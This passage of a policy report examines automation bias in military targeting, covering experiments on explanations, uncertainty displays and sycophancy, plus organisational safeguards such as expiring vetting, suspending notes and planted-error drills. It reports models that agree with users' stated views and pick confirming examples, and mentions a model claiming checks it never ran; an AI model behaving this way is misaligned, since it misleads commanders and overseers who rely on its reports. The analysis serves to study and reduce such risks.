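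That remark is a clear case of automation bias, since the player had just learned what was wrong with the plan. But it is one remark in one game, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They also argue that such models are by design unable to reason about unprecedented situations. Their example is an exercise on a Chinese cyber-attack in which neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan. The students missed it too, so the example isn't evidence of a weakness specific to machines. Newer models may have overcome some of the limits found with GPT-4o.

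### Explanations and citations in an experiment

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes people accept a model's wrong answers. The researchers gave 308 American adults questions that most people in a pilot test had got wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw an answer from an invented model called Theta and then gave their own. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three real web pages, both, or neither.

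| What came with the answer | People accepted it when right | People accepted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

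The best display depends on how often the model errs. If half its answers are wrong, these rates imply that people do best with sources alone, giving the correct answer 53 per cent of the time. If only one answer in ten is wrong, they do best with both, at 74 per cent against 69 per cent for sources alone. These figures treat accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, so a headquarters that fears striking a school more than missing a depot might still prefer sources alone.

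Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. Participants in another experiment also did little checking. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) records that they checked a single citation in 24 of 96 cases. Those who checked more also trusted the answers less, though perhaps they checked because they were already suspicious.

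The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment led to mostly accurate pages, but in a headquarters, a citation may lead to the record that caused the error. A summary of the Minab site that correctly cited the database of record would still have been wrong.

### Expressed doubt

Chatbots commonly carry a general warning that they make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more specific warnings on 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person judged eight answers to difficult medical questions, four of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw the model's uncertainty shown as a percentage for the whole answer, a percentage for each step of the argument, or red shading on the words where it was highest.

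| Display of doubt | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A percentage for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No display made people significantly more accurate. Shading made them agree with the model more often overall, 73 per cent of the time compared with 67 per cent without it, perhaps because the unshaded words looked approved.

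The percentages for each step did not raise agreement, but people who saw them searched the web less and clicked on links in about 32 per cent of cases, against 56 per cent in the group without any display of doubt. Other figures for their clicking rate in the same paper are even lower. One participant who saw the percentages explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. A detailed account of the model's doubts seems to have replaced outside checking. In a headquarters it would be a poor substitute, because the doubts come from the same system as the answer.

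These percentages were a language model's own estimates, which are often too confident. The researchers did not select them for accuracy, and more accurate ones might have helped more. The wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

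### When explanations increase misplaced trust

Kim and colleagues got explanations for Theta's wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why each one was correct, and it produced a plausible paragraph every time. If a model can explain a wrong answer as easily as a right one, an explanation is hardly evidence that the answer is right. Explanations still raised people's confidence and made them less likely to want to ask a further question.

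The content of an explanation can still be useful. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it was consistent. An editor who removes the contradictions from a model's draft may therefore remove the best clue that it is wrong.

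The Brazil explanation was easy to check because anyone can compare two numbers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) gives a slightly broader condition, that checking must be easier or more worthwhile than trusting.

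An analyst can check the explanation "three trucks at the north door at 01:40" in seconds by opening the warehouse footage. The explanation "consistent with established patterns of military logistics" sounds more expert but would take her days to check. Explanations like the second are likely to increase misplaced trust, especially when the reader is short of time. Explanations also made Israeli personnel less averse to AI recommendations, but this is an improvement only where the recommendations are right.

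### Models that agree with the commander

Language models tend to agree with views the user has stated, which researchers call sycophancy. In a headquarters, the stated view may be the commander's, as when a staff officer types, "The general thinks the attack will come from the north. Does the reporting support this?" If the model agrees, its answer may go into the briefing as a second opinion even though it partly repeats the general's own, which is a new form of circular reporting.

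Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured GPT-5.4-mini's tendency to agree with users, both by default and with instructions that put accuracy above agreement. On one benchmark, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time by default and 54.8 per cent with the instructions. On another, in which a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the model was right 59.6 per cent of the time by default and 81.9 per cent with the instructions.

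They then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the default. An armed force that chose its software by user ratings might therefore choose a version that gives in more easily. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions. Because such questions have no correct answer, the study can't show that the model's agreement misled anyone.

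In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) told 557 people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to guess the rule over three rounds. A chatbot gave them a new example after each of the first two guesses. The rule was "three even numbers", but many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". The example 8-10-12 fits both rules, so people can't tell from it that their guess is wrong.

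| How the chatbot chose its examples | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| Examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction on examples, but told to be flattering | 11.8% |
| Examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The harm comes from how it selects examples, not from invented facts, since every example it gave could be true.

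Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that this can mislead even a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how the examples were chosen. Suppose an officer believes a brigade is about to attack and asks a model for reports. It returns five, each of a kind twice as common before an attack as during an exercise. If they were a random sample, they would multiply the odds of an attack by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32. But if the model selected reports that fitted the officer's theory, and would have found five during an exercise too, the reports should leave the odds unchanged.

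In their model, people start with different guesses, and the share of the group holding each guess matches that guess's probability given the first evidence. The chatbot then gives each person examples that fit their own guess. The shares stay the same on average, but individuals become more certain. If 70 out of 100 officers started with the wrong theory, about 70 would still hold it, with more conviction.

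A model that usually agrees is more informative when it disagrees. Suppose a general is as likely to be right as wrong, and the model endorses his view 95 per cent of the time when he is right and 70 per cent of the time when he is wrong. Its agreement raises the probability that he is right only from 50 to 58 per cent, while its disagreement lowers it to 14 per cent. A staff that welcomes agreement but rewrites the question after a disagreement therefore discards the stronger evidence.

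### Remedies in the design

One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. According to *AI Watchdog*, this kind of measure has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have when people make a single decision. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among participants who dislike effortful thinking.

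In the War College game, organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan, but Donovan's plan still influenced the team once they allowed it. A delay may therefore achieve little unless people use the time to write down their own answer. Wilcox and Metcalf likewise recommend thinking a problem through before "running it by" a model. For imagery, software could show the analyst a picture without boxes and reveal its labels after she has typed her own, though this wouldn't help with footage she never opens.

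Software can also prompt users to explain why its output might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which such prompts reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. People found the most effective versions frustrating, and staff with a long target list would have a strong incentive to type anything that dismissed the prompt.

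Showing contrary evidence may not correct for a model that agrees too much. In the number puzzle, people who saw random examples did best, while those who saw contradicting examples did not do significantly better than those who saw confirming ones. So a staff officer might do better to ask for all of last week's reports on the brigade, or a random sample of them, without mentioning the general's theory. He can ask for the strongest contrary report afterwards.

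A screen that marks stale data should show the date of the observation, not of the latest recalculation. It should also avoid giving too many warnings. In the earlier example, only 10 of 500 warnings concerned buildings that had become civilian. A narrower rule might warn only about town buildings whose use nobody has confirmed for five years. If that produced 60 warnings and caught 8 of the 10, about one warning in eight would be right instead of one in 50. The rule would miss two civilian buildings, so records without a warning should still show their age.

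Finally, a system can list what it has not checked. Such a list might have corrected the reported belief among some Central Command staff that Maven would flag old intelligence. The list should come from a log of the searches the software ran, because a language model can write "cross-checked against current maps" without having opened a map. A search tool also needs to be able to report that it found nothing. deepCOM could have answered the trick question about the air strike by saying that none of the 50 articles named another participant.

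West Point cadets relied more on advisers described as well tested, even though the description was worthless, so any such label has to be true.

### One summary in two forms

Here is an invented summary of the warehouse in the style of a finished staff report.

> The warehouse is a confirmed rocket storage site under army control. Multiple sources, including imagery and human reporting, corroborate regular night deliveries. Confidence: 87%. Updated 06:10 today. Recommend approval.

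The next version uses only information that the staff already had.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | Possible rocket store. Only one source mentions rockets. |
| Informant, 1 March, graded B2 | Saw trucks unload long crates at night and believes they held rockets. Has not been inside. |
| Drone footage, 3 March, 01:40 | Three trucks at the north door. The software's score of 87% is for "truck". An analyst has viewed the footage and agrees. |
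| Database of record | "Army depot". The entry is nine years old. |
| Evidence against | On 4 March an imagery analyst wrote that the east end looks like a clinic. Nobody has followed this up. |
| Not checked | Public maps, daytime use, no-strike list. |
| What would change the judgement | Patients or medical staff at the east end, or a sighting of rockets inside. |

The first version is misleading, although none of its facts are invented. There were several sources for the trucks but only one for the rockets. The 87 per cent was real but referred to the trucks, and 06:10 was when the program last recalculated its score. "Confirmed" came from the old database entry and the informant's belief, neither of which confirms anything about the building today.

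An officer who reads the second version can send a drone over in daylight or have someone look at a map. He can also challenge a particular line, which is easier than challenging the word "confirmed".

A form with an "Evidence against" field takes longer to read. US forces struck roughly 340 targets a day early in the Iran campaign, and at one extra minute per target, a single reader would need another five hours and 40 minutes a day. Staff could also come to fill in the form by habit, and typing "none" in that field is as quick as typing "confirmed".

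## Organisational safeguards against unwarranted deference

A form with an "Evidence against" field helps only if someone fills it in honestly and someone else must act on the answer. Both depend on the organisation's rules about who checks a target, how recent the check must be, and who may skip it. Almost nobody has tested such rules in a working headquarters, so the evidence for them comes mostly from past accidents and from other fields, such as airport security.

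### Vetting with an expiry date

An expiry date on target vetting guards against records that were once correct but have become outdated. Suppose 2 per cent of the military buildings in a database pass into civilian use each year. After ten years without a check, about 18 per cent of the entries would be wrong. If someone checked every entry every two years and found all the changes, the share would never rise above 4 per cent.

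The rule could work like this:

1. Each entry shows the date of the last observation that supports it and a lifetime that depends on the type of site. A runway might get five years and a building in a town one year.
2. When the lifetime runs out, the software removes the entry from the pool of targets that planners may propose.
3. An analyst finds new evidence of what the site is used for and enters its source and date.
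4. The intelligence agencies vote on the renewed entry as they would on a new target.
5. If a commander wants to strike an expired target anyway, a named senior officer records why.

Vetting is now optional under American doctrine, so making it mandatory would require changing that doctrine. The case for doing so is that mandatory vetting might have caught errors such as the one in the Minab record. Entries for protected sites also need expiry dates, because the entry for the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was out of date when the embassy was bombed.

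The last step, senior approval, is the easiest to turn into a formality. If CNN's account of Minab is right, a flagged site already needed a senior officer's approval, and senior officers gave it. A daily limit on exceptions might help, because a commander who may approve only ten has to decide which matter most. Renewal can also become a formality, because a busy analyst can open an entry, see nothing odd and reset the date. The software should therefore accept a new date only with a new observation attached.

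Most of the work falls in peacetime. If 10,000 entries each expire after two years, analysts would have to renew 5,000 a year. At two hours each, that is full-time work for about six people. Even six might be hard to get, given Jack Shanahan's complaint that he could barely find people for targeting.

### Confirmation from separate data

Renewing an entry achieves little if the analyst consults the same old file. The ICRC recommends that users of decision-support systems be able to check an output against another source of information. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) notes that US forces had come to rely on several intelligence sources in recent years to reduce civilian harm. Whether the sources got their information independently matters more than how many there are.

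To find a separate source for a building's entry in the database of record, an officer lists everything behind the entry and traces each item back to whoever observed it. He rules out a map printed from the database and an analyst who read the entry before looking at the image. He then asks someone who has seen none of this material what the building is for. If the answer differs from the record, the target stays on hold until someone explains the difference.

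An officer who asks an analyst to check a machine-generated label should not mention what the label is. In a small experiment published in 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before, but said the prints came from a notorious false match. Four of the five no longer called them a match. An analyst who hears "Can you confirm the army depot?" may be influenced in much the same way.

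Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 20 have become civilian buildings. A separate source flags 80 per cent of these (16) but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the real military sites (49). About one in four of the 65 flags is correct, and resolving them all at two hours each takes 130 hours.

The second-source rule becomes a formality when staff count sources without tracing their origins. They can tick the "second source" box if two documents have different serial numbers, even if both repeat the same database entry.

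### A note that suspends the record

On the Vincennes, before the Belgrade bombing and reportedly at Minab, somebody noticed something relevant and nobody had to respond. A headquarters could turn such a remark into a challenge by letting it suspend the official record:

1. Anyone with access to an entry can attach a note of one sentence, such as "The east end looks like a clinic."
2. The entry's status changes to "contested" on every screen that shows it.
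3. Staff may go on preparing the target, but nobody may approve a strike on it.
4. The responsible producer has to answer by a deadline and cite evidence other than the contested entry.
5. If no answer comes, the suspension stays in place.

The fifth step reverses the burden of proof, because silence now counts against the record. The rule also makes a challenge take less effort. In the earlier model, requiring only one sentence lowers an analyst's challenge threshold from 53 to 37 per cent. The threshold falls to 14 per cent if a mistaken note also does hardly any harm to her career.

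Toyota's factories have long used a similar rule. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to summon a team leader, and the line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of the work area. Most pulls therefore cause little disruption. But a rocket launcher, unlike a car on an assembly line, may move away while people are checking it.

Too many notes could defeat the rule. If 50 arrive each day and the producer's office can answer only 40, 300 will be unanswered after a month, and somebody will be tempted to close them in bulk with "reviewed, no change". An opponent might also exploit the rule by painting a playground outside a barracks to make it look civilian. For both reasons, the producer needs enough staff to investigate notes properly.

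### Dissent and devil's advocates

A note about one building will not correct an assumption that a whole headquarters shares. In early October 1973, senior Israeli analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers arguing that an Egyptian exercise near the Suez Canal might be cover for an attack. His superior did not pass them on. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

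Israeli Military Intelligence afterwards set up a small devil's-advocate unit, often called *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". According to Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, the unit's experienced officers argue against the division's assessments and send their papers directly to the head of Military Intelligence and other decision-makers. Analysts can also put their disagreements with superiors in writing.

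These arrangements did not prevent the surprise of 7 October 2023. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack more than a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan. According to the newspaper, a colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The Israeli press reported that the head of the devil's-advocate unit also warned of a clash with Hamas in the weeks before the attack. If that is correct, the unit did its job but its readers were free not to act; otherwise, it probably shared the prevailing assumption. Judging the unit by this failure alone would be unfair, since outsiders can't count the errors it may have corrected over 50 years.

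A devil's advocate unit also has trouble being taken seriously. If it objects to every assessment, its objections carry no information. If it objects to, say, 60 per cent of wrong assessments and 20 per cent of right ones, an objection triples the odds that the assessment is wrong. The unit therefore has to agree sometimes, even though its job is to disagree.

Sincere dissent may work better than appointing a devil's advocate. In group experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people came up with more new ideas when someone really disagreed with them than when someone only played the role. But sincere dissenters need protection. The US State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, under rules that forbid reprisals and require the department to reply. When about 1,000 diplomats used it in January 2017 to object to a travel ban, the White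 House press secretary said that they should "either get with the program or they can go". Replies usually take weeks, so a channel like this suits policy disputes better than objections to a strike planned for the next day.

Yee-Kuang Heng, who writes about decisions to use military force, argues that questioning groupthink matters even more as decision-support systems spread. In a targeting cell, a devil's-advocate team could take a random sample of the software's recommended targets each day and write the strongest case that each one is civilian. Sampling would keep the work manageable, and random selection would prevent planners from choosing which targets the team saw.

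### Qualified operators and certified units

A different failure occurs when the people using a system don't know in which situations it works. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes five recommendations about this, all concerning people and organisations rather than technology.

Commanders should first decide when, where and for what purpose staff may use a system, and withdraw permission if conditions change. CSET cites the precedent of the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, which can fire by itself but which crews allow to do so only under strict conditions. Operators should then train in the classroom and in practice, and those involved in lethal decisions should pass an exam suited to their role. CSET names the NGA's training programme as an early example. The whole unit also needs certification, which it has to renew often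 because the system and its surroundings change. A responsible-AI officer in each unit would advise operators and report incidents, much as a safety officer does. Those reports would go into a central repository, and the military would publish some of them.

CSET supports these proposals with precedents, not experiments. People who had seen system errors during training later checked more, which is some indirect evidence that training can help. But knowing a system's limits does not always prevent overreliance. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. McNeill presumably knew the system's limits, yet he found it so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, which he admitted was "not a recommended use".

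In December 2023 Tesla tried to make drivers more attentive with a software update for two million cars, which added more prominent alerts and suspended the steering function for drivers who repeatedly paid too little attention. Drivers got a text summary but no training, and videos suggest that the instructions were easy to ignore. Four months later, the American road-safety regulator began investigating both the function and the update. An army would probably do little better if it sent its analysts only a page of release notes after each change to a targeting program.

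The Pentagon already has difficulty staffing this kind of work. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed one official from each of ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps with education on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people but employed only three in February.

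Qualification becomes a formality if candidates have to define automation bias but never see a wrong output. Certification also becomes a formality if a unit has different people a few months after it passes. A responsible-AI officer may hesitate to report an incident caused by the commander who writes her appraisal, so she should be able to report it directly to a higher headquarters.

### Logs of acceptances and overrides

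Certifiers need to know how a unit actually uses its software. CSET recommends routine logs of use and effectiveness. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, also calls for systems to keep a readable trace of their reasoning.

A useful log would record what the software recommended, which evidence the officer opened, how long he took, what he decided and why. Someone then has to find out which recommendations were right, because the acceptance rate is not very informative by itself. In a hypothetical comparison, two units each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

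| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 80 | 10 |
| Right ones rejected | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong ones accepted | 20 | 90 |

Units A and B both accept 90 per cent of the software's recommendations. Unit A is good at finding errors, but unit B finds no more than it would by rejecting every tenth recommendation without looking. A commander who saw only the acceptance rate would think the two units equally careful.

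Angelova and colleagues used records of this kind to assess judges' overrides of a bail algorithm, but a similar assessment is harder in the military. A bomb may destroy the evidence of what a building contained, and if an officer rejects a target, nobody may ever find out what was there. A headquarters would have to pick some accepted and some rejected recommendations at random and investigate them more thoroughly than usual, preferably before any strike.

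Logs can also make deference worse. If superiors study only the overrides, officers will learn that accepting an output draws less attention than rejecting one. A target, such as overriding 5 per cent of outputs, would be no better, because officers could meet it by overriding whichever recommendations were easiest to reject. A language model's reasoning traces can mislead, as can its other explanations.

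### Drills with planted errors

In a drill, the organisers know the right answer because they planted the error themselves. Airport security has used such drills for more than two decades. Software adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test.

Planted errors address people's tendency to miss things that are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. An analyst checking a program that seldom errs faces the same problem, even if she knows its weaknesses well.

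For a targeting drill, a separate team could copy real files and alter some of them. It might relabel a known school as a barracks, or put today's date on an observation made nine years ago. Staff would then process these files along with ordinary ones, without knowing which had been altered. To keep the drill from causing a mistaken strike, the altered files would need a hidden block that prevents anyone from assigning a weapon to them, and the team would have to remove them all afterwards.

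The team should also include correct outputs that look surprising, such as a real command post in a former bakery. Otherwise staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything unusual. Even with these included, a perfect score on 20 errors doesn't prove much, because a unit that misses 14 per cent of errors still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 20.

Drills lose their value if staff know the date or if every planted error is obvious. If drills are frequent, an analyst who finds a real error may assume that it is another test, reject the file and tell nobody that the database is wrong.

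### What official rules required in late 2026

The main binding duty comes from the customary laws of war, which, as Human Rights Watch explains, require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The ICRC considers that relying solely on one decision-support system is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the available information. This is an influential interpretation rather than a rule about software. What counts as feasible is also open to dispute, since a check that is feasible for a warehouse may not be feasible for a launcher about to fire.

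The Department of Defense's binding Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), governs autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover programs that analyse intelligence or recommend targets. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to such programs and to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves them.

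A chance to do so arose on 5 June 2026, when a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. But the memorandum's stated aim, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Gallego asked how the new version would guard against the risks of using targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which could bring such software under the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a revision.

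Other American documents are weaker. The Pentagon's six responsible-AI principles call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, but the official who led the audit told KJZZ that they come from a memo, not a department instruction. The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's report, says the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, adds that the doctrine tells forces to avoid relying too heavily on AI outputs without human control.

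Congress was considering stricter rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would be binding only if it became law.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is the international document that deals most directly with the problem. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It says states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. But it is not legally binding, and it leaves each state to decide what training is enough.

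Proposals at the UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, their text may not cover a program that only recommends targets. The proposals would bind only states that join a treaty containing them.

None of the binding rules specifically requires an expiry date, a note that suspends a record, or a log of overrides, but a commander could argue that one of these measures is the only practical way to meet the duty to verify.

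### Delay, false alarms and rejected advice

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington at which critics raised this concern. The obvious remedy is to have more people check targets. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. With 340 targets a day, six stages and 20 minutes per review, that would take 680 hours a day, or 68 people working ten hours each.

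Those 68 people would be only a small fraction of the staff the software can save. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 soldiers with Maven did targeting work that had required 2,000 in 2003. Adding 68 reviewers would bring the total to 88. A demonstration is easier than a war, and the two workloads may not be comparable, but the figures suggest that armies would have enough people for some checking if they kept some of the posts the software makes unnecessary.

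Adding staff cannot remove all the delay that checks cause, and the harm from delay depends on the target. It makes sense to apply the strictest rules to buildings and to let crews act faster against mobile launchers they can see. Delay can still lead to deaths when the target is a building. If a mistaken warning delays a strike on a real rocket store by a day, the opponent may fire some of the rockets in that time.

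Warnings about automation bias can lead staff to reject correct outputs. Suppose a program identifies 90 of 100 buildings correctly, and a warning makes staff reject one output in five regardless of the evidence. On average, they would avoid 2 errors but discard 18 correct identifications. Another general warning could do more harm than good for people who already prefer human analysts, like the Israeli personnel in Shandler's experiments.

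A warning that specifies where a model tends to fail is less likely to make staff distrust it everywhere. For example, "Check detections in towns, where this model has been wrong 36 per cent of the time" gives staff no reason to reject the model's detections in the desert. Certification tests and drills could supply such error rates. They would also show whether a warning had helped, provided the organisers counted the correct outputs that staff rejected as well as the wrong ones they accepted.

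### One target file

The invented warehouse file can show how the safeguards would differ in practice. Suppose the army left the building seven years ago, and it is now a furniture market with a clinic at the east end, so the informant was wrong about the rockets and the "army depot" entry is out of date. On 5 March, the day after the imagery analyst's message about a clinic, planners propose striking the building the next day.

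| Safeguard | What happens to this file | Does it stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting with an expiry date | The entry lapsed years ago, so an analyst has to find out what the building is used for now | Yes, unless someone grants an exception or renews the entry from the old file |
| Separate data | Someone who has not seen the label looks at a daytime image or a local map | Probably, if the image or map is recent |
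| Note that suspends the record | The message of 4 March makes the entry "contested" | Yes, until the producer answers with other evidence |
| Devil's-advocate team | The team reviews one target in 20 | Probably not, because it has only a 5 per cent chance of picking this one |
| Qualified operator | She knows that the 87 per cent score refers to trucks, not rockets | Only if her doubt leads to a further check |
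| Responsible-AI officer | He has taught staff to ask how old an entry is | Only if somebody asks |
| Log of overrides | It records who accepted the target and what they had read | No, but it may help prevent the next mistake |
| Drill with planted errors | Staff found a similar error last month | Perhaps, because they are more alert |

Only an expiry date, separate data and the suspending note act directly on the outdated record. If each has a 70 per cent chance of stopping the strike and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent.

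The three safeguards may not fail independently, because a commander in a hurry could waive them all at once. If he does so one time in five, the chance that the strike goes ahead rises to about 22 per cent. Adding a fourth safeguard that he could also waive would reduce this by less than two percentage points. Halving how often he waives them would reduce it by about ten points. One way to do this would be to require the consent of an officer who has no part in the operation and no deadline to meet.
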